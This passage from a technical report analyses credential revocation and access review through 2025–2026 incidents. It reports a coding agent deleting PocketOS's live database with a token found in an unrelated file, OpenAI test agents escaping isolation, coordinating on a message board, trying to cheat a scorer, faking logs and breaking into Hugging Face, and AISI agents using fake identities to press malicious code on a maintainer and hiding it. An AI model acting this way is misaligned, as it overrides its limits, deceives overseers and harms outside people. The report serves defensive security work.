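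Salesforce was therefore right to revoke everything at first, but it is harder to judge whether the cut needed to last three weeks. Gainsight's customers spent most of that time waiting for Mandiant's investigation, which ended on 5 December without establishing where the tokens had come from, apparently because the surviving logs were insufficient. If Gainsight had already been using short-lived tokens that worked only from its own network addresses, stolen tokens would have been much less useful, and Salesforce might have felt able to reconnect it sooner.

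Salesforce responded the same way in June 2026, when it disconnected another outside product, Klue, after detecting unusual activity that may have exposed some customers' data, according to Salesforce (2026). Companies that depend on such a connection would do well to plan for losing it without warning, even if nobody steals their own token.

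## Tokens with more reach than their owners knew: Vercel and PocketOS, April 2026

In April 2026, two companies were harmed through tokens that could do far more than their owners needed. At Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, a thief used a token that an employee had granted to an outside AI tool. At PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, an AI coding agent found a token in a file and used it to delete the live database. Carefully reviewing each token beforehand would probably have prevented the harm. Revocation was much more likely to help at Vercel, where somebody could have cancelled the token weeks before the breach came to light, than at PocketOS, where the deletion took about nine seconds.

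### "Allow All"

The AI tool came from Context.ai. According to its statement of 19 April, *Security Update* (2026), the company launched AI Office Suite in June 2025 to help people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets with AI agents. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel wasn't a customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings for Google Workspace, which holds its email and documents, appear to have permitted this.

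According to CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems*, researchers at the security firm Hudson Rock found that a Context.ai employee had searched for ways to cheat at the game Roblox in February 2026 and picked up Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and tokens. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired investigators, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the environment, which ended the consumer product. It did not realise until 19 April, partly from information Vercel gave it, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens before the shutdown.

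The thief used one of those tokens to get into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. From there, according to Vercel (2026), the thief got into the employee's Vercel account, then into internal systems, and finally read customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and developers often store database passwords and keys for other services in them.

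Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" to stop anyone from reading its value later. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out that this option was off by default, so a developer who added a payment key without changing the setting left it readable to anyone with enough internal access. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, said Vercel encrypted all variables in storage. The encryption didn't help much, because the thief could get Vercel's systems to decrypt any variable that wasn't marked sensitive.

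Vercel has not said how many customers lost secrets. It first reported a limited subset of customers, then found a small number of additional accounts after it and its partners searched nearly a petabyte of logs. It also found some break-ins that seemed unrelated to Context.ai. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October, almost six months after first disclosing it.

### The weeks when somebody could have cancelled the token

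Context.ai had good reason to cancel its users' tokens in March, because it knew that an intruder had been in the environment behind a product that acted in users' accounts. Closing the environment kept the intruder from stealing more tokens there, but the tokens already stolen still worked.

Cancelling the tokens would also have had almost no downside. Context.ai was shutting the product down, so no legitimate agent still needed them, and the usual worry that revocation will break something didn't apply. Context.ai might have needed help from the company whose service the connections ran through, but OAuth has a standard for revoking tokens.

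Context.ai discovered the intruder sometime in March and learned of the stolen tokens on 19 April, so there were between 19 and 49 days in which the tokens could have been revoked. It is harder to tell how much of the harm fell within that time, because neither company's statement gives the date the thief first used the token. Trend Micro puts the entry into the Workspace account in March and the reading of variables in March or April. Revoking the token in March could therefore have prevented the whole breach at Vercel or only the later part.

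Cancelling the Google token might not have been enough if the thief had already got into the employee's Vercel account, because Vercel issued the login session itself. Transitive revocation would have had to end both the token and the session, which requires the two companies' systems to share a record that the session came from the token.

Changing the employee's password wouldn't reliably have worked either. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password cancels tokens for certain products, including tokens that let outside applications read mail. Tokens for other products may remain valid.

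There may have been another chance on 10 April. A Vercel customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, wrote that OpenAI had warned him that day about a leaked key, and that he had kept the key only on Vercel. Trend Micro rightly treats this as a single report, not proof that Vercel knew. The key could also have leaked in one of the unrelated break-ins, which Rauch attributed to malware on people's computers. But if the report is correct, a stolen secret was already circulating nine days before Vercel told customers to replace theirs.

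With a correct list of the outside applications connected to staff accounts and the permissions of each, Vercel's administrators could have prevented the breach without detecting a thief. Depending on when the employee signed up, they had up to nine months to notice that an AI tool the company had never bought could do nearly anything in a work account. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) quotes Rauch on wanting to protect other organisations, and Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that their administrators could look for it. Those who had such a list could check in a minute or so.

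The stolen variables included downstream secrets. Neither cancelling the Google token nor listing the variables that weren't marked as sensitive could have made those secrets safe again. Vercel warned customers that they would still need to replace each secret even if they deleted their projects or accounts. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects might have to check 500 to 1,500 of them, and the list showed customers where to start.

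### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. The company's founder, Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it came across a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

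The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database. The request needed no confirmation. Crane says it all took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. It fits the known facts, but the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The deletion request and the token's permissions are much stronger evidence.

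Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He also claims that every Railway token has full power over everything, which Railway disputes. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says it offered tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even one environment within it. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to pick and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

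Crane was therefore wrong that all tokens were equally powerful, but he seems right that they weren't limited to particular operations. The three kinds of token differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that could change domains but not delete storage, although Railway did offer finer permissions to outside applications through OAuth. If PocketOS had used a narrower token to manage its live system's domains, that token might still have been able to delete the live database, while a token restricted to staging would have been safe.

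A correct list of what the token could do might well have prevented the deletion. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known, which is believable, though he wrote it in hindsight. As with Drift, the list would have had to show actual permissions, not just a label such as "token for domains".

A list of what the *agent* could reach would have been harder to get right. Nobody had granted the agent access to Railway, but it could read a file containing a token that gave access to the account. An operator who wants to fill in the agent's full row of the access matrix has to search everything the agent can read for credentials and find out what each one gives access to.

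Instant revocation couldn't have saved the database, because the deletion had finished before anyone knew about it. Revoking the token was still worth doing because the token gave access to every workspace in the account, and Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse.

### How much a faster cut saves

A simple formula helps to compare the two incidents:

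harm before the cut = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time for revocation to take effect)

Better revocation technology mostly shortens the last of the three times. In the Drift theft of August 2025, twelve days passed between the first known theft and the revocation. If the harm built up evenly over those 288 hours and the last hour was spent waiting for the revocation to take effect, cutting that hour to one second would have prevented about 0.3% of the harm. Detecting the theft one day sooner would have prevented about 8%.

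The table applies the same change, from an hour to a second, to several cases. The case with an alarm is invented.

| Case | Time before the cut | Harm saved by instant revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, from first known theft | 12 days | 0.3% |
| Vercel, if Context.ai found the intruder on 31 March | 19 days | 0.2% |
| A theft that sets off an alarm, with 5 minutes to detect and decide | 65 minutes | 92% |
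| PocketOS | The deletion took 9 seconds | None |

Instant revocation helps operators a lot if they notice problems quickly and have decided in advance what to do about them. It makes hardly any difference for operators who take weeks to notice, and they would do better to spend the money on alarms.

The formula also assumes that the cut is complete. If operators end a twelve-day theft but miss a route that carries a tenth of the data, and take another ten days to find it, the thief gets another full day's worth of data. That is 24 times what instant revocation would have saved. Completeness is therefore a better argument for transitive revocation than speed.

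Harm seldom builds up evenly. The thieves in Cloudflare's Salesforce system, for example, looked around for days, then took the support tickets in a few minutes. If revocation had taken an hour to take effect, a decision to revoke before about 10:15 on 17 August would still have protected the tickets. After 11:15 even instant revocation would have been too late, so it would have helped only if the decision came in the hour between. The thief at Vercel may have worked in a similar way, since Rauch described a pattern of "rapid and comprehensive" requests once an attacker has a key.

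The formula of harm rate multiplied by time doesn't apply to PocketOS, because a single request did all the damage. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is very quick, but the damage was already done. A system can contain a single destructive request only by refusing it, holding it for approval, or making it reversible.

### The case for looking beforehand

Reviewing access in advance doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. If an administrator at Vercel had removed Context.ai's access in January, it wouldn't have mattered that the thief was fast, that Context.ai missed the theft of the tokens, or that nobody at Vercel was watching the account. If Crane had replaced his token with one that had no access to production storage, the same mistake by the agent would have produced an error message.

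Advance review also limits irreversible harm, such as the theft of secrets. It would have had little downside in these two cases, because nobody had a use for the excess access. PocketOS didn't need to delete databases to manage domains, and it's hard to see why a tool for making presentations should need every permission in a work account.

This is a strong argument for careful review. Financial and health regulations already require many organisations to review access regularly. Managers receive a list of their staff's permissions and mark each one to keep or remove. If such reviews worked well, large organisations would have few dangerous permissions left.

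### How access reviews go in practice

In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten access management specialists what share of permissions in medium and large organisations they thought was excessive. The average answer was 22.8%. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of a real review, in which managers removed only 1.2% of the permissions they looked at.

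If both figures applied to an organisation with 10,000 permissions, it should remove 2,280 of them, and the review would remove at most 120, or about one in nineteen of those. The comparison is rough, since one figure is an estimate by experts and the other comes from a single case, but the estimate would have to be far too high for the review to seem effective.

Access reviews are difficult partly because there is so much to review. The people Jaferian and colleagues interviewed for *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) described problems with scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. Baumer and colleagues write that a large organisation may need hundreds of managers to review hundreds of thousands of permissions. The managers have other jobs to do, and many of the permissions have names they don't understand.

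The incentives also favor keeping permissions. When a manager removes one that somebody needs, that person complains within the day and everyone knows who is to blame. Keeping an unneeded permission usually has no consequences, and everyone who approved it in earlier years shares the blame if it does. One of the specialists described a system that required reviewers to write a note about each permission, where one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

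Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 102 students in Germany, most of whom had some background in business computing or IT security. Each student reviewed 160 permissions, half of them excessive, in a fictional marketing department. A one-page description of the department contained everything they needed to decide correctly. The students took 22 minutes on average, and the excessive share of the remaining permissions fell from 50% to 21.6%. The averages imply that a typical student removed about 60 of the 80 excessive permissions and about nine of the 80 good ones.

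This is far better than 1.2%, and suggests people can review access reasonably well when the list is short and they know what each entry is for. Even so, they missed a quarter of the bad permissions. They also kept more than they should have, although no colleague would complain about losing access. The paper suggests a bias towards leaving things as they are.

The researchers tried to counter this by filling in the answers beforehand. Some students got a form with every permission marked "keep", others got a form with every permission marked "remove", and the rest had to choose for each permission. Those who started from "remove" cut 77 permissions on average, compared with 68 for those who had to choose, but they weren't significantly more accurate. Both groups with filled-in forms finished sooner and found the work less tiring than the group that had to choose.

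Two students apparently didn't review anything. One kept every permission on a form marked "keep", and the other removed every permission on a form marked "remove". Six students finished in six minutes or less, which leaves barely two seconds per decision, and their accuracy was much lower than the average. (Two of the paper's authors work for the company that sells the review software used in the experiment, though results like these are hardly an advertisement.)

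AI agents make it even harder to tell whether anybody checked. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied approvals of code changes at his own company, Bashi AI, a small financial software firm. These approvals serve a similar purpose to access reviews, since an auditor takes the record of an approval as evidence that a second person examined the change. From 3 October, the company's rules required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main code.

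Between then and 16 October, all 263 changes that people or their agents merged had the required approval. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Sometimes the agent passed on a decision Manji had made, and sometimes he left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which approvals the agent had decided, and GitHub showed all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji.

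The agents reviewed the code before approving it, and most of their approvals went through a script that required every automatic test to pass. But an auditor couldn't tell from the approval whether a person had looked at the change. The same would be true of an access review if a busy manager let an agent fill in the form. Manji's account could also switch off the approval rule, and his company's agents did this around individual changes in the days before 3 October. This is another example of a credential with more power than the job required.

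A typical periodic review might therefore have missed both April problems. At Vercel, a manager would have seen an AI tool among many applications and might have asked the employee about it, who presumably liked it. At PocketOS, a small company, Crane would have been reviewing his own token, which he believed was only for domains.

A narrower review has a better chance. Vercel could have listed the outside applications that had every permission, and PocketOS could have listed its tokens that covered a whole account. Both lists would probably have been short enough for someone to read properly. Baumer and colleagues similarly suggest splitting reviews into meaningful groups and treating dangerous permissions differently from harmless ones.

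Better still, the company can prevent excess access in the first place. Vercel could have blocked employees from granting "Allow All" to an unknown application, and Railway could have made the narrowest token the easiest to create. Trend Micro recommends that organisations periodically require outside applications to reapply for access. Grants would then lapse unless someone renewed them, so people's tendency to leave things alone would reduce access rather than preserve it. Some useful connections would lapse too, but their users would notice.

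### Undoing what revocation can't

PocketOS got its data back because Railway recovered the database, not through revocation or a list. For more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Before the recovery, he restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental firms whose customers were arriving to collect cars that the system had no record of. He and the firms reconstructed the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery.

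Crane had believed the recent backups were gone because Railway kept them in the same volume as the database. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of all customers' data at another site. He doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from. Either way, the data survived because the agent's request hadn't destroyed every copy.

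A backup therefore protects against a misbehaving agent only if the agent's credentials can't be used to delete it. Ordinary precautions against hardware failure, such as keeping copies in two cities, don't guarantee this, because one request could delete both copies if the same token controls them.

Railway now advises customers to back up important databases with scheduled copies of the volume, a feature that can restore the database to a chosen moment, and separate exports that the customer controls. The exports are the most useful against an agent with a powerful Railway token, if the customer stores them elsewhere under a different credential. But a company that exports once a day can lose up to a day of bookings.

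Delayed deletion avoids that loss. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through its website, and the customer could cancel the deletion during that time. Requests from programs, including the agent's, skipped the delay. Railway has since extended the delay to them.

The delay leaves time for detection and revocation. Under the new rule, the volume would still have become unavailable immediately, causing an outage at PocketOS. But Crane noticed within ten minutes, so he would have had almost two days to cancel the deletion and revoke the token. The harm would have been an outage of perhaps half an hour.

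Even with a 48-hour delay, a rarely used archive deleted at four on a Friday afternoon would be gone by Sunday afternoon, before anyone comes back to work. The delay also doesn't help if the agent's token can shorten it or erase the volume immediately. Making a deletion final should require a credential that no agent can find in a file.

PocketOS's complete recovery didn't undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday. Payments and emails are harder to reverse than deletions because they reach people outside the system. But a company can hold large payments for a few hours, much as Railway now holds deletions.

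Delays and backups could not help Vercel's customers, because the thief had copied their secrets rather than deleted them. The only real protection against copying is to keep the thief from reading the data, which in Vercel's case meant removing a permission that an employee had granted to a slide-making tool.

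## AI agents that left their tests and reached real systems, 2026

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one request. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent days breaking into another company, Hugging Face, and agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing tried to deceive strangers on the internet. Both operators could switch their agents off, which nobody can do to an ordinary thief. But ending an agent's run doesn't cancel the credentials and accounts it leaves behind, and in both cases later agents found and used some of them.

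### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion into the company's production systems by AI agents of unknown origin. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well AI models can attack software. OpenAI turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent ran in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but the agents got past the isolation. They also started leaving messages for each other in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI provided.

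OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes, so the figures are approximate.

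The agents were trying to cheat on the test. In its own report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that a scorer would read through their work and reject such answers. They hoped Hugging Face would have more information about the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the answers.

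On 10 July an agent found 14 working tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents obtained credentials from Hugging Face's own production systems and shared those too. By 13 July they had credentials for its internal network, cloud accounts, source code and staff messaging, as well as dozens of keys to other companies' services. They had also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

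### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a system that uses AI to sort security alerts. The agents got their first production credentials early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. It fixed the security holes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, and advised its users to replace their own tokens.

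Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 actions by the agents to find the extent of the damage. Its staff had AI models work through the log to list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first refused to analyse the attack commands, so they ran an open model on their own machines.

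Hugging Face couldn't tell from the log whose agents these were, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were attacking the company's own research systems. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

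Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as when OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. The victim and the operator made this connection only by comparing stolen credentials, a week after the attack had ended.

By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

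The agents' own message board was useful evidence because Wijk and colleagues could trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so follow a credential or a method from one agent to the next. The board worked a little like Gligor's graph of copied capabilities, except that the agents could have altered it, because they had gained administrator rights over Artifactory before OpenAI saved a copy of the board. The researchers think it unlikely that the agents changed much, but can't rule it out.

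The transcripts of the agents' work are also imperfect. Wijk and colleagues found faked command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all apparently small trials of a technique for fooling the scorer. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means logs kept elsewhere. Either way, investigators who rely on an activity log need to know whether the agent could have influenced its contents.

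### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop this before it affected anyone at Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call still decided that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also covers this decision.

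The evening before that alert, agents had made themselves administrators of Artifactory and created two new accounts with administrator rights. If the responders had read Artifactory's list of users on 27 June, they would probably have seen two administrators that nobody at OpenAI had appointed, and would then have been very unlikely to let the test continue. This may be the best argument for a plain access list from the incidents of 2023 to 2026, because the check would have taken minutes and the responders were already looking at the right system.

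They found an unauthorised account only on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory. This time OpenAI took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt version online early the next morning, with the vulnerable routes blocked. The leaders of the response still didn't realise that the agents had been cooperating through a message board, although on-call staff had seen the board a week earlier.

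OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online. That afternoon they started a new message board.

### Whether a review of the agents' reach would have caught this

OpenAI intended the agents to reach little more than their own environments and Artifactory, and a list that short would have reassured anyone reviewing it. NIST's guidance on rogue agents warns that such a list covers only what the operators meant to allow.

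Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames the failure on bad design. OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other but let them all use Artifactory, a shared component with network access. A reviewer could have seen this without knowing of any specific security hole, by asking what the agents could reach and then what Artifactory could reach. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara involves a similar chain.

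Such a review would have shown that one undiscovered hole in Artifactory was enough to give internet access to agents trained to attack software. That should have been a good reason to restrict Artifactory's connections, or at least to watch them closely. The review couldn't have revealed the actual holes, which OpenAI says nobody knew about at the time.

The review might also have led OpenAI to stop giving many agents the same Artifactory credential, a practice with the same drawbacks as sharing a password. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tests in July. But agents could still use parts of the rebuilt Artifactory without logging in, so revoking a credential would not have blocked their access to those parts.

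At Hugging Face, a correct list would have helped if it had traced the same kind of chain, starting from the machines that processed users' datasets. These machines handled files from strangers, yet a break-in there led to credentials for the company's internal network and source code. A reviewer who had seen that connection might have separated the systems. The lists of users would have helped less, because the 14 tokens belonged to real users who were authorized to have access.

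### Stopping an agent and cancelling its credentials

When an operator stops an agent, it takes no further actions. When somebody revokes a credential, nobody can use it any more, whether or not the agent is still running. During July each of these happened without the other:

| Date | What ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The agents' credentials for Artifactory | The models, which OpenAI put back into cybersecurity tests two days later |
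| 12 July | Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face | The Hugging Face credentials they had shared |
| 13 July | The agents' access to Hugging Face | Agents at OpenAI, and a key they had stolen from Artifactory |
| 19 July | The ExploitGym runs that were under way | Administrator accounts that agents had created |

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The researchers don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs. The attack slowed a lot but didn't end. Agents that were still running could use the credentials the others had collected, and just after midnight on 13 July they downloaded Hugging Face's source code.

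On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens. Anyone with this key can make new tokens, including an administrator's. The agents left a copy in a part of Artifactory that anyone in the test environment could read. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test came across the copy and used it to make themselves administrators.

Stopping every agent from the earlier test and cancelling their tokens wouldn't have prevented this, because the key was still there and could still be used to make new tokens. OpenAI would have had to replace the key, invalidating everything ever signed with it, including legitimate users' tokens.

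An operator should therefore both stop the agents and revoke the credentials, and stopping the agents first is usually safer. An intruder who is still active can steal replacement credentials as fast as the defenders issue them, which may have happened to Trivy's maintainers. Hugging Face couldn't stop the agents first because they were running at OpenAI, and neither company knew it. It had to close the holes and revoke the credentials while the remaining agents were still trying to use them.

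### When the agent can look for another way in

If an ordinary program's token stops working, the program fails until somebody fixes it, but an AI agent may try something else. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face wrote that AI agents increase the number of paths an attacker can test and "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced".

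The agents also shared what they found. Early on 11 July, one agent discovered how to extract files from a Hugging Face server. After another reproduced the method and posted it on the board, hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined in. A defender who blocks 99 out of 100 attempts is still in a poor position if the agent that succeeds can tell all the others how.

Revoking a single grant is therefore less effective against such agents than against a thief with one stolen token. Transitive revocation is also less effective, because nobody had granted the agents the 14 user tokens. Those tokens would still have worked even if OpenAI had instantly cancelled everything it had given the agents and everything derived from it.

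A cancelled credential is as useless to a resourceful agent as to a simple script. Wijk and colleagues quote or paraphrase the reasoning of a few agents that lost access on 13 July. One considered making a new token and then decided to wait. Another thought the server was overloaded. A third posted on the message board that its token was now invalid. These are a few cases from a very large body of material, so they don't show that agents generally give up. According to OpenAI, though, the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day.

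OpenAI's attempt to shut the agents out on 5 July failed within three days, whereas Hugging Face's attempt on 13 July held. Hugging Face had fixed the holes, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials beyond those it knew the agents had taken. But it also had fewer agents to shut out, because most had stopped the day before. Nobody can say how much of its success came from the thorough clean-up rather than luck.

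Instant revocation could have helped Hugging Face most at 05:04 on 11 July, when agents first posted its production credentials on their board. This assumes Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion and could close the hole at the same time.

Once the agents had copied the private code and data, neither a list nor revocation could have undone the copying. Hugging Face had one advantage over Cloudflare and the victims of the Drift theft, because the company holding the data was willing to cooperate. OpenAI could lock away or delete the copies in its own systems and help remove those the agents had put on outside services. But the agents had passed some private data through public pages, and OpenAI couldn't delete any copy a stranger had downloaded.

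### The UK institute's 19 actions

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests the abilities of new AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

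AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to download tools, so none of them escaped. It had also switched off the filters that normally keep the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought it needed to.

In the worst of these cases, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

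This behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. When they found the malicious change, they stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. All the runs had ended within an hour of the alert. AISI went through all 122 only afterwards, to find out what else had happened.

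AISI was right to stop the test first, because hardly anyone outside a laboratory depends on one. Stopping a test by mistake wastes some computing time and may annoy a researcher. The same reasoning applied at OpenAI on 27 June.

AISI already knew that the agents could reach the internet, so a correct list of what they could reach would have changed nothing by itself. It had accepted this risk for earlier, less capable models, and writes that it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A useful review would have covered whether the access was still suitable for the new models and which websites they needed. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding finer network controls.

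The software project's access list wouldn't have helped either. Anyone may propose a change to such a project, and the list correctly gave the maintainers the power to approve changes.

Transitive revocation would have had little to revoke, since the agents did most of this without credentials from AISI. They opened accounts on public websites, as anyone can. AISI could cut their internet connection, but it couldn't close the accounts. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed those instructions. AISI and GitHub had to find and remove what the agents had left there. Cutting the connection as soon as the alert came would have shortened about three days of activity by less than an hour.

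Neither revocation nor review could unsend the messages the agent had sent to real people, some of which carried harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm and gives much of the credit to the maintainer and to a member of the public who was suspicious enough to open the code only in an isolated environment. The agent couldn't bypass the maintainer's approval by finding another credential, though AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow.

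### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described measures it had taken since the summer. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An AI agent is a model plus a program that carries out the model's instructions, so an agent can't decide on new actions once its model's output stops.

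The training rule may be the more important of the two because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. But OpenAI hadn't given the agents in ExploitGym direct internet access either, so the rule will protect outsiders only if it also blocks indirect routes through shared systems like Artifactory. In its August report, OpenAI said it was blocking both direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work and adding separate layers of network controls, so that a single failure wouldn't be enough to let an agent out.

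The events of 19 July give an idea of what the halt system could achieve. These are the times in UTC from OpenAI's report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the tests |

Responders first tried to stop anything five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. If they had still not decided to act until 17:37, even a halt that took only 35 seconds to carry out would have come almost three hours after the agents read the secrets. Those secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool.

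OpenAI's new rule for deciding when to pause would have helped much more. When staff on duty receive a serious warning from the monitoring of models' reasoning, they now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Such a rule would have stopped the tests at about 12:34, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. On 27 June, too, the responders could have stopped the test but chose not to, so a faster switch would have made no difference.

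A halt also leaves the agents' credentials valid, and programs that an agent has already started may keep running. At Hugging Face, agents had installed a script that checked for new instructions every five seconds. If OpenAI had halted its models on 12 July, the script and the stolen credentials on the message board would still have been there. The administrator account from 19 July existed until 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the tests. Early that morning, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, which was possible only because they had found them.

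Even a halt requires a correct list of everything that is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the research model and closely related models had stopped. They later found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

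## Experiments in cutting off what an AI agent has delegated

An operator can cut off every agent that depends on a given AI agent without identifying them, but this often stops some agents that should have kept working. Cutting off exactly the right ones requires someone to track who delegated access to whom. Researchers built and tested both approaches in 2026. Their experiments also showed that a job an agent started before the cut may still finish after it, a problem neither approach solves by itself.

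### Which agents should lose access

*VERA*, published in August 2026, treats delegation as a directed graph. Each point is an agent, and an arrow from one agent to another means the first delegated access to the second. The graph starts from one or more roots, such as a company's administrators, whose authority everyone accepts. An agent has authority if a path of arrows leads to it from a root.

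Call the graph G, and suppose somebody withdraws one delegation, the arrow e. Then reach(G) is the set of agents that have a path from a root, and G \ {e} is the graph without that arrow. The agents that should lose access are:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "except", so these are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal but no longer have one. A program can find them by searching the graph twice, once with the arrow and once without it.

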